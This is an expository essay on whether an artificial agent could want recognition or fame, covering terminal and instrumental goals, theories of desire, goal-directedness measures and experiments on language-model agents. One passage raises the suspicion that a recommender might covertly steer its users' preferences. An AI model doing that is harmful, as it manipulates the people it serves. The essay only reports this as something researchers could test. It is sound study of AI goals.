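# Can an Artificial Agent Want to Be Recognised or Famous? How Its Goals and Sub-Goals Form

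## Goals, utility functions and sub-goals

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of an objective. A thermostat loosely meets that definition, as do chess engines and the software assistants that book travel or write code with little supervision. Engineers usually express the objective as a quantity to maximise, such as games won or tasks completed. Some human objectives depend on other people's attention or opinions, such as wanting to be noticed, well regarded or known by name. Decision theory and machine learning are as relevant as the philosophy of mind to whether an artificial agent can have a goal of that kind and how it would acquire one. Philosophers disagree about whether machines have desires, but one can define a goal and distinguish kinds of goals without settling that dispute.

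Suppose a blood service runs a software agent and gives it a single instruction, to recruit blood donors. The agent can write to people, answer their questions and book their appointments. It can also spend time making itself known, for instance by posting under its own name or offering interviews to local newspapers. The instruction does not mention the agent's name, its reputation or anyone's opinion of it.

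### Outcomes and numbers

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, such that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. For the recruiting agent, the simplest rule counts new donors. With invented figures, four possible outcomes would look like this:

| New donors | People who know the agent's name | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 | 50,000 | 30 |
| 31 | 0 | 31 |
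| 5 | 50,000 | 5 |

An agent with this utility function is indifferent between the first two outcomes and prefers the third to both. It would give up being noticed by 50,000 people to gain one more donor.

Agents choose actions, however, and an action only makes some outcomes more likely than others. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay of 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky works through the smallest possible case. A man's sister has pneumonia. The outcome in which she lives has utility 1, the outcome in which she dies has utility 0. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given that action:

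EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Giving penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it 0.3, so the man gives it. The utility function assigns values only to the sister's life and death, not to penicillin itself, so he chooses penicillin only because it makes her more likely to live.

In a model this simple, actions lead directly to outcomes, so there are no means. Yudkowsky explains that means reappear once the agent represents the steps in between. If state B tends to lead to a desired state C however the agent reaches B, the agent can save effort by first working out how to reach B. He regards this as a computing shortcut, which the agent should drop when B would not lead to C. For example, someone who wants to drive to a shop needs to be inside the car, but would not get in by tearing off the door with a steam shovel.

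A utility function over outcomes therefore does not mark anything as "instrumental". If newspaper interviews bring in donors, the recruiting agent has a reason to give interviews because of its beliefs about newspapers and donors. If those beliefs change, the reason can disappear even though the utility function stays the same. Adding the means to the function alongside the end would not help. *terminal vs instrumental*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes instrumental value as a property that an event derives from its expected future, so adding such values together can count the same good twice. An agent that gets one point for each donor and another for the interview that brought the donor in has a different utility function from an agent that gets points only for donors, and will sometimes choose differently.

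### Ends and means

A terminal goal, which some writers call a final goal, is one an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal, also called a secondary goal or sub-goal, is one it pursues only because it serves another goal. (Yudkowsky calls both "values", a word that has a separate technical meaning in machine learning.) *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which humanity makes in large amounts but not for its own sake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives an example closer to the subject of this report, a blogger who tries to write insightful posts to gain subscribers. Within this example, good writing is an instrumental goal and readers' attention is the terminal goal.

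An agent can want something for its own sake and still give it up to avoid a worse outcome. The man with the sick sister would let her die if her recovery somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, but her life is still one of his terminal goals. A thing can also be both an end and a means. *Intrinsic values*, a philosophy teaching page from the University of Hong Kong, defines instrumental and intrinsic value so that one object can have both, and a person may well enjoy being known while also finding it useful.

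Terminal and instrumental goals also differ in how an agent pursues them. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake and who has run out of cocoa. While getting cocoa, this person will avoid breaking the eggs or ruining the oven, because the cake needs those too. After the cake is baked, the person no longer has a reason to protect the oven. An instrumental goal therefore has unstated limits set by the larger plan. If being known is only a means for the recruiting agent, it has no reason to stage a publicity stunt that makes the whole town remember its name but frightens people away from giving blood.

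### Planning, reward and human text

How an agent forms sub-goals depends on how it works. A planning agent has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and searches that model for the action with the highest expected utility. Its sub-goals are steps in this search. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes advanced agents as able to split complex goals into sub-goals and adapt their strategies as circumstances change. If a planning agent learns that nobody reads the local newspaper, it drops the sub-goal "get into the newspaper" the next time it calculates.

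An agent trained by reward does not need such a model. Reward is the number that the agent receives, or that its trainers assign, for a single step. In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) stress that the learner has to find out which actions bring the most reward by trying them, without being told which to take. Barto's handbook article on reinforcement learning defines the policy as the rule the agent uses to select actions. For every state, the policy gives the probability of each possible action. Training adjusts those probabilities to increase reward over time.

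In this field, value means the total reward that an agent can expect from a state onwards, as distinct from the reward in that state:

V(s) = E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … | the agent starts in state s]

Most systems discount later rewards, but the idea is the same. Reward and value can differ widely. If the blood service gives reward only for completed donations, the morning after an interview brings zero reward but has a high value if donations usually follow interviews. Learning to estimate value is thus one way a means can acquire a numerical value that the designer never assigned.

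The designer also has to decide what to reward, and what matters is often hard to measure. The designer may instead reward a proxy, which is a measurable quantity used in place of what they care about. For example, the blood service cares about usable blood, but it might reward completed sign-up forms because they are easier to count.

The makers of a language model first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of human writing, without giving it a utility function or a reward. It learns to continue a text much as the people who wrote such texts would. The makers then have people rate its answers or choose between them, and adjust the model to make the kinds of answer people prefer more likely. In one common method, they fit a reward function to the raters' choices and train the model to score well on it, which makes the learned reward a proxy for what the raters want. When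 such a model works as an agent, it gets its task in words and may write out a plan that includes sub-goals.

The terminal goal of a system like this is less clear than that of a planner with a utility function written into it. In *Terminal Value*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek equate the terminal value of a general AI with a utility or reward function with the maximisation of that function, but add that the concept does not usefully apply to every AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows for vague goals, and for goals that no one has stated but that observers infer from what the agent does.

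### Breaking the link

Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is difficult because the same act can be an end or a means. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe a woman, Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream in front of her AI assistant. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them but believe they are good for her health. This single choice fits both explanations. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she likes vegetables better, it will cook her more of them when it should have looked for a healthier ice cream.

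The two readings differ in how the behaviour responds to a change in the facts. A working test for an instrumental goal is to break the link between the means and what it serves, tell the agent, and see whether it stops pursuing the means. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who wants chocolate has put his car keys in his pocket to drive to the supermarket when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. He takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza by telephone. He gives up the drive because it was only a means to the chocolate, which he still wants.

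The blood service could test the recruiting agent by closing registration to everyone except people who have never heard of the agent and whom it contacts directly, telling the agent about the change, and watching whether it keeps giving interviews. If the interviews stop, being known was an instrumental goal. If they continue, there may have been a promotion, the change by which an agent comes to pursue an instrumental goal as a terminal goal. But fame could still be serving some other goal that the blood service has not thought of, and an agent for which being known is both means and end might only give fewer interviews.

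A related test changes the outcome but not the link. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if, once another action is guaranteed to bring about the same outcome, that action becomes just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. The test identifies every outcome that gives the agent a reason to act, whether as a means or an end, so a coffee-fetching robot intends both to obtain the beans and to deliver the coffee. Guaranteeing that the recruiting agent would be well known whatever it did would therefore show whether it gave interviews in order to be known. Breaking the link between being known and attracting donors would then show whether being known mattered for anything beyond donors.

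Ward and colleagues tried their version of the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana" once, and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped if the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued if the user mentioned an apple. When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", the model tried to elicit "monkey" first, a sub-goal it had previously had no reason to pursue. Another case in the paper is awkward for the test. GPT-4 translated a French text on making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had been translating in order to teach him. It seems more likely that the extra sentence drew attention to the explosive. Telling an agent something changes its input, and the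 agent may react to the wording.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a larger experiment that handles this better by comparing matched conditions over many runs. It gave ten language models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The rules permitted the shortcut in two of the conditions, but it helped with the task in only one of them. The models took the shortcut in about 17 of 210 runs when it helped and about 1 of 210 when it did not, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. This is the pattern expected of an instrumental goal, but the base rates are low, and the experiment recorded only the models' behaviour, so their underlying goals remain uncertain.

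Psychologists have used tests of this type on animals for decades, and have found that the results can be misread. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of brain research, describes two such tests. In contingency degradation, an animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then supply the food whether it presses or not, and the pressing declines. In devaluation, they let the animal eat its fill of one food and see whether it still works for that food. An animal that keeps pressing in these tests does not necessarily value pressing for its own sake. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* treats such persistence as the mark of a habit, a response made regardless of its consequences. An artificial agent trained by reward could likewise keep giving interviews because its policy still produces them. One way to tell whether this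 is a habit or being known has been promoted to a goal is to block the interviews. An agent whose goal is to be known should then look for another way to become known, while an agent acting from habit would have no substitute.

The agent also has to learn of the change. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if experimenters fail to spoil the outcome properly, they will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that the link-breaking version failed to reveal habits in people. How to tell an artificial agent about the change depends on its design. One can correct a planner's model directly and inform a language model in a sentence, but a reward-trained agent that understands no language has to discover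 the change by acting, and until it does, its persistence shows very little.

### From attention to fame

"Being known" covers several things, some of which require more from other minds than the rest do. Attention requires only that others notice the agent or its output, whatever they think of it. A passer-by gives attention to a poster by glancing at it, and a reader gives attention to the recruiting agent's messages even when reporting them as spam.

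Approval means that others judge the agent or its output to be good. They can do this without knowing who produced the work, as when someone marks an unsigned answer as helpful. Acceptance means that others let the agent take part or let its work stand, whether or not they approve. A forum moderator who finds the recruiting agent tiresome can still leave its posts up, and one who admires the posts may have to delete them under the forum's rules.

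An agent is recognised when others credit it in particular with a merit or achievement. They must be able to tell the agent apart from others like it, believe that it did the thing, and count that in its favour. If donors thank the blood service for a well-run campaign, they approve of the agent's work without recognising the agent. With software, it can be hard to say which particular agent is being credited, because one program can run as many copies under a single name and a new version can take over the name. Fame is recognition by many people who do not know the agent directly, so it depends on people passing the credit along, in newspapers or by word of mouth.

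Any of these can be an end, a means, or one motive among several. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants the tax deduction and wants her friends to think she is a good person. No single reason would have been enough. The third reason is a wish for approval, but the example leaves open whether she wants that approval for itself or for what her friends might do for her. A software agent usually learns about people's opinions through proxies, such as counts of views, ratings or mentions of its name. Automated traffic can raise a view count even when nobody has noticed the agent.

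## Whether a machine that optimises can be said to want something

A program that counts mentions of its own name and acts to raise the count behaves, in one respect, like a person who wants to be known. Whether the program wants anything depends on what wanting is. Philosophers have developed several theories of desire, mostly with people and animals in mind, and different machines qualify under different theories.

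### Labels and borrowed goals

Programmers often name parts of a program after mental states. Someone could create a variable called GOAL and store "be famous" in it. Renaming the variable X17 would not change an ordinary program's output, so the name is no evidence that the program has a goal. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* traces the term for such labels to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who attacked his field's habits in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). The same objection applies to the words "reward" and "utility" in machine learning.

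A badly named variable may still function as a goal, so the complaint does not show that the program lacks one. To find out, one has to look at what the variable does. The renaming argument is also weaker against a language agent, a program in which a language model receives its instructions and notes as text. Changing the note "you want to be famous" to "you want X17" changes the model's input, and will probably change how it acts.

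A sceptic can also grant that a machine pursues something but deny that the goal is its own. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil observe in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) that a Mars rover does not choose whether to explore, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not choose whether to predict them. They propose a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. To meet it, a system's actions and goals must always be influenced by what it has learned and achieved as an individual, what it can do, and its surroundings. They judged that the language models of 2024 did not meet this threshold, but that a model with a memory and further modules might.

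This threshold may be right for agency but too strict for wanting. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that it is not up to a cat whether it eats catnip, but most people would say that the cat wants the catnip.

### Ascribing a goal because it helps

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that it is legitimate to say a machine wants something when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. His best-known example is the thermostat. *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (gigasquid, 2012) summarises it as having three possible beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

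McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine can be useful even when, as with the thermostat, its wiring explains everything it does. He gave the example of a program whose complete code is available. One could in principle work out its behaviour by simulating it, without mentioning goals. But its state at a given moment is usually not observable, the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and a fault is often easier to find by asking what the program wrongly "believes". He acknowledged that these reasons all concern the limits of human knowledge. He thought the same was true of other higher levels of description, as when people program in a high-level language without thinking about transistors or explain each other's behaviour without thinking about neurons.

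McCarthy considered each mental quality separately and was stricter about ascribing some than others. He thought most machines that solve problems have beliefs, but few have beliefs about beliefs. He also suspected that human motivation has many accidental features that Martians might lack and engineers would not be inclined to build into machines. A wish for fame could be one of these features.

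According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them predicts its behaviour well, and explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermostat probably fails the second condition, because its simple wiring diagram already explains everything it does. A chess program meets it, since an opponent who thinks "it is after my queen" predicts its moves far better than one who tries to follow its code.

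### Dispositions and sentences

Many philosophers think that whether an agent desires something depends on the agent itself, not on whether it is useful to describe it that way. On the most common version of this view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applied this and several rival theories to the language agents of Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent starts with a written description of its occupation, relationships and goals. The program keeps a running list of what the agent observes, and a language model uses the important entries to plan the agent's next day.

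One of these agents had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used the answers in its planning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little besides the goal connects so many conversations or explains why the party gradually took shape. They conclude that the agent has a desire on both the dispositional view and Dennett's. The episode is fairly strong evidence of organised behaviour, but a disposition also includes what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose, such as if everyone had refused.

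Representational theories also require a state inside the agent that represents the desired thing and causes the agent to pursue it. This is hard to check in most systems, but in a language agent the state is an English sentence in a file. The sentence has a meaning, the program feeds it to the model, and the agent's plans depend on it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to avoid concluding that such agents have desires in this sense too. They concede that psychofunctionalists, who define desire by its role in human psychology, would disagree because a language agent's internal workings are very different from a human's.

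A novelist can give a character beliefs and desires and then work out what such a person would do. If a stored description plus consistent behaviour were enough for having desires, the character would really have them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer this objection with the case of a marionette. However complex its behaviour, the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain why it happens. They suggest that the marionette therefore has no desires of its own, and that the novelist's character has none for the same reason.

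It is not clear that language agents pass. If the underlying model works out what a person with a given description would do, the model resembles the novelist and the Smallville agent resembles the character. One could avoid this conclusion by treating the model and its files as a single agent, or by denying that the model alone has thoughts about anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do doubt that a language model by itself has desires stable enough to make it an agent. The engineers, at least, are not puppeteers, because they have no thoughts about the individual party invitations.

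### Reward and feeling

A disposition may also not be enough for a desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw switched off, for no further reason. He would act like someone who wants radios to be on, but it is odd to say that he wants this. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get a thing from being genuinely attracted to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who discuss his view, suggest that for a language agent, genuine attraction might mean that the disposition came about through reasoning towards its basic goals, so rote habits would not count.

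Timothy Schroeder, another critic of the dispositional theory, ties desire to the reward system, through which humans normally form their desires. If wanting something means treating it as a reward to learn from, Quinn's radio example is no longer a problem, because Quinn doesn't say that the man who turns on radios learns anything from their playing. Chess programs that learn from winning would fit this account well, but ordinary thermostats would not, because they learn nothing. The account is harder to apply to the many deployed models that no longer change with experience after training. Its defenders have to explain whether these models lost their desires when training stopped, or never had any because the reward came from the trainers' software.

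The most demanding view, the hedonic theory, holds that an agent desires something only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when the thing seems to be the case. A machine without conscious experience would then have no desires, however skilfully it acted. The theory fits the wish for fame to some extent, since that seems to be partly a wish for the pleasure of being admired. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act purely from duty, without pleasure, and still have a moral desire. They add that we could become convinced that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether the aliens felt anything.

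The reply about duty seems better than the one about aliens, because a defender of the hedonic theory can say that we would only be assuming the aliens have feelings like ours. Many philosophers also explain pleasure by desire, rather than desire by pleasure, so that an experience is pleasant because one wants it. If they are right, a machine's lack of feeling would not show that it lacks desires. Whether any existing machine has feelings is an open question, so on the hedonic theory it is also an open question whether any existing machine wants anything.

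### Almost any behaviour maximises something

Almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying that a machine wants whatever its utility function ranks highest does not settle this dispute. Even a stone maximises a function that gives points for lying still. Suppose the agent that recruits blood donors tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to post a message. It posts on Monday and Wednesday but not on Tuesday, which is one of eight possible patterns over the three days. The agent has perfectly maximised a utility function that gives 1 to that pattern and 0 to the other seven, although it acted at random.

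This is the triviality problem. If every agent, coin and stone maximises some utility function, having one is not enough to have a goal. A goal must rule out some possible behaviour, but the functions in these examples only describe what the agent has already done, so they don't help predict what it will do next.

Dennett's approach has a different weakness when the system is a large neural network. Treating a person as rational yields good predictions because observers already know roughly what people tend to want, but no one has comparable knowledge of a new network with a trillion parameters. Incompetence is also a problem, because an account that recognises goals only in optimal behaviour would miss that a bad chess player is trying to win.

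Research on trained networks instead defines an optimiser by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible plans for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. That excludes the stone and the coin. But "explicitly" is hard to define, since it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also fails to distinguish a planner from a simple procedure that improves a solution in small steps. One alternative is to replace the single criterion with several abilities, each of which comes in degrees. They include understanding that one is part of the world, considering long plans, choosing plans by their results, and changing a plan when circumstances change.

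A system may not be trying to do what people selected it to do well. Insects build complex societies without planning them, because their evolved instincts are enough. Likewise, a program that engineers have tuned to keep people watching may be very good at it without pursuing it as a goal.

### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), captures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. In their running example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The candidate utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

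The calculation starts from a set of model mice that pursue the cheese with varying competence. Each model is as random as it can be for the average utility it achieves, so that it contains no assumptions beyond the goal. In this example they all take the form

P(action) = exp(β × EU(action)) / Σ exp(β × EU(each possible action))

where EU is again expected utility and β expresses competence. With β = 0 the model mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more reliably. The measure then takes the model that best predicts the real mouse, here the one with β = log 2, which also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability that this model assigns to the real mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the goal-directedness of the mouse. A mouse that always went to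 the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. The set includes incompetent models, so a clumsy mouse can still have a goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because the cheese is equally useful for predicting the movements of both. An agent that hid from publicity at every opportunity would likewise score as high for fame as one that always sought it. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of adding a minus sign for performance below chance, which would separate the two.

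One test of the measure used a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff to avoid and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. The score fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell when the target area grew from one square to as many as four along each edge, even though the agent still acted perfectly. Success at an easy task is weak evidence that an agent is trying, so we have less reason to ascribe a goal to a program that attracts a few glances than to one that becomes known under its own name across a country.

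MacDermott and colleagues deal with the triviality problem by defining utility over outcomes that exclude the system's own actions. If actions were included, every agent that follows a fixed rule would get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. They therefore think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. The score depends heavily on which outcomes are chosen, so an agent devoted to something that nobody measured could score misleadingly low. For this reason, they describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. The method also requires trying out other ways of acting in the same environment, which is much harder in a society than in a simple grid.

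### Objections to measuring at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. One of their technical cases is a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is then as good as every other, and a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching hard. MEG gives both mice zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviour counts as equally directed at the missing cheese. This is harmless if the score is read as evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues read it, because watching a mouse where there is no cheese does not reveal whether it likes cheese.

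Their objection about how finely to describe goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. These are different goals, but each would explain the same run. Wanting to be known has at least as many versions. An agent might want mentions in newspapers, credit for recruiting donors, or credit for anything at all, and observers have to choose which of these to test before they measure. Observing the agent in new situations can distinguish some of these goals, but a more detailed description is always possible.

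Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse to the grid. Each mouse then has to predict what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This matters more for fame than for cheese because fame consists of other people's beliefs, and people change their minds about someone they suspect of seeking attention. A model with one agent in an otherwise passive world leaves out this reaction.

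They are equally doubtful about looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned, but it did no better than chance. The result shows that one cannot simply read a task off the weights, at least with the classifiers they used. It is weaker evidence about methods that record a network's activity while it works.

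They conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the model an observer has chosen for it. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with many agents, but they accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Dennett could agree with most of this. He holds that several descriptions of one system may predict it well, but it does not follow that any description will do.

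### A language model in a maze

Combining behavioural evidence with evidence about what a system represents can reduce the dependence on behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They showed it complete mazes drawn in text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to dense walls. They compared each move with the best possible one.

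The model made more mistakes in larger and denser mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze, which leaves its difficulty the same, made no significant difference, so the model was not simply favouring one direction. When it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded in all 100 attempts. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that training had linked keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association competed with the instruction.

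They then tried to decode how the model represented the maze. They trained a small network to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The decoder was right for roughly 70% of squares. It placed the goal and the agent close to their true positions but was imprecise about walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best moves on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

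That is useful evidence for a representational view of goals, but it has limits. The real maze predicted the model's moves somewhat better than the decoded map did, which Arghal and colleagues attribute to reducing a blurred position to a single square. Altering the network's internal activity changed the model's choices only when the researchers altered all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. A representational theory requires a state that causes the behaviour, and the study does not reliably establish this. The study also covers only one model and a goal stated in the prompt.

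### A thermostat, a recommender and an agent with a public

The theories give different answers when applied to particular machines. The table lists what each theory would allow one to say three machines want: a household thermostat, a recommender that selects videos to maximise clicks, and a version of the recruiting agent that keeps an estimate of who has heard of it and what they credit it with.

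| Account of wanting | Thermostat | Recommender | Agent that models its public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical: a label is no evidence | Nothing | Nothing on the strength of the word "reward" | Nothing on the strength of a variable called "fame" |
| Interpretive | A comfortable room (McCarthy); probably nothing (Dennett) | Clicks | Fame, if this predicts its behaviour better than its task does |
| Dispositional | A set temperature, at most | Clicks | Fame, if it tends to seek fame in varied circumstances |
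| Representational | Nothing, or very little | Clicks, if an internal state stands for them and drives its choices | Fame, if such a state drives its behaviour and does not just inform it |
| Reward-based | Nothing, since it does not learn | Clicks, while it learns from them | Fame, if it learns from being credited |
| Feeling-based | Nothing, unless it feels | Nothing, unless it feels | Fame, only if it can take pleasure in it |

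The thermostat does not want fame on any of these accounts. It may still affect what people think of it, because residents who are warm may praise it. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues shows that if a system affects one outcome only through another, it is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. If the residents' praise depends only on room temperature, the thermostat could therefore score above zero for praise, but never higher than for temperature. A goal of controlling temperature explains its behaviour at least as well as a wish for praise and doesn't require it to have thoughts about residents, so there is no reason to attribute that wish to it.

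The recommender's clicks are signs of attention to a video, and any credit goes to the person who made it. Because clicks do signal attention, it is easier to mistake the recommender's goal for a wish for fame. If users clicked slightly more often when they did not know that a recommender existed, a system that maximises clicks would do better in obscurity. MacDermott and colleagues mention the suspicion that a recommender might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction, which can be tested by measuring its goal-directedness towards those preferences. Even a clear result would not show a wish for fame, which requires some grasp of the difference between "they liked the video" and "they give me credit for finding it". Few machines in McCarthy's day had beliefs about beliefs, and a simple recommender like this one does not need them.

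The agent that models its public can represent itself, other people and what they think of it, as a wish for fame requires. But representing fame only takes beliefs, and many agents need beliefs about other minds for ordinary work. McCarthy's example was a trip-planning program that has to ascribe knowledge to travel agents. The recruiting agent may need to know whether people have heard of it just to choose the right opening sentence. Decoding "50,000 people know my name" from its internal activity would therefore not show that it wants to be famous.

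Behaviour is ambiguous here as well. Suppose people give blood only because they have come to know the agent, so that all its influence on donor numbers comes through its fame. The theorem that ruled out vanity in the thermostat now implies that the agent's score for fame will be at least as high as its score for donors, even if it cares only about donors. MacDermott and colleagues call such an instrumental goal pseudo-terminal, because the agent's behaviour does not distinguish it from a terminal one. Telling the two apart requires changing the situation, as in the test that cuts the link between being known and attracting donors. MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that interventions might separate true goals from those that only happen to fit the agent's behaviour.

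A change of this kind can show that the agent pursues publicity for more than the donors it brings, but not that it pursues fame. It may instead be pursuing the count of mentions it uses to track public attention. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a therapist who tells a client that she is really searching for recognition, and they use the case to argue that a goal need not lie wholly inside the one who has it. A person can accept or dispute such a diagnosis, and much in her life bears on whether it is right. For an agent that has only responded to a number, there may be no fact that makes "recognition" a better name for its goal than "mentions". One could test this by filling the count with mentions from automated accounts, telling the agent that no person wrote them, and seeing whether it keeps looking for people.

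## Recognition as a goal given by the designer

If an agent has only ever responded to a count of mentions, it may be wrong to call its goal "recognition". A designer could try to remove this doubt by making recognition the agent's terminal goal from the start. It is fairly easy to argue that an artificial agent could have such a goal, but harder to write the goal down, because it has to refer to what other people believe and why they believe it.

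### Almost any goal with almost any intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which an agent can use to become famous as well as to cure diseases. His examples include an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that wants to calculate digits of pi for ever. The thesis equally allows for an AI that only wants people to credit it with achievements.

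The thesis does not make such an AI likely. Bostrom warns against reading human motives into machines, and quotes Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed monstrous aliens carrying off women. The artists had apparently assumed that aliens would find women attractive. Bostrom thinks that intelligent aliens from a social species might care about their reputation, because evolution would have shaped them too, but an artificial mind need not care about reputation for its own sake. He adds that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

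He also attaches several conditions to the thesis. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motivations, because these take up memory. A label may not count as a motivation unless it affects the agent's decisions. Some combinations of intelligence and motivation might not last in a mind that can change itself. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon stop being intelligent. The thesis is about which agents are logically possible, and Bostrom notes that giving an agent a particular goal may still be difficult in practice. Fame depends on the beliefs of many people, so wanting it is probably too complex a motivation for very simple machines.

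### Would a clever agent lose interest?

Fame may seem too shallow a goal for a highly intelligent agent. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses a similar objection by Müller and Cannon. They argue that since people can question whether their goals are sensible, an AI that surpassed people in every kind of reasoning should be able to as well. It should then see that a goal such as making nothing but paperclips is not worthwhile. The argument would apply equally to fame, which people sometimes decide was not worth chasing.

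Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal is different from having a motive to change it. An agent whose only terminal goal is fame judges every action by how much fame it brings, and giving up the goal would usually bring less fame. The agent could write an excellent essay on the emptiness of fame, and would do so if the essay was likely to make it famous. Bostrom makes a related point about rationality, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. We may call this man irrational, but he could still plan superbly, and planning is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence.

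People do change their final goals after reflection, however, so Dung needs to explain why an AI would be different. He suggests comparing an AI's final goal to the human drives for food and oxygen, which people do not argue themselves out of. That comparison fits fame badly, because people do lose interest in it. His stronger suggestion is that in many current AI systems, something other than the system's own reasoning sets the goal. In reinforcement learning, the designers supply the reward function and can train a sophisticated model to maximise something as simple as a video game score. Dung leaves open whether this would still work for an agent that can handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world.

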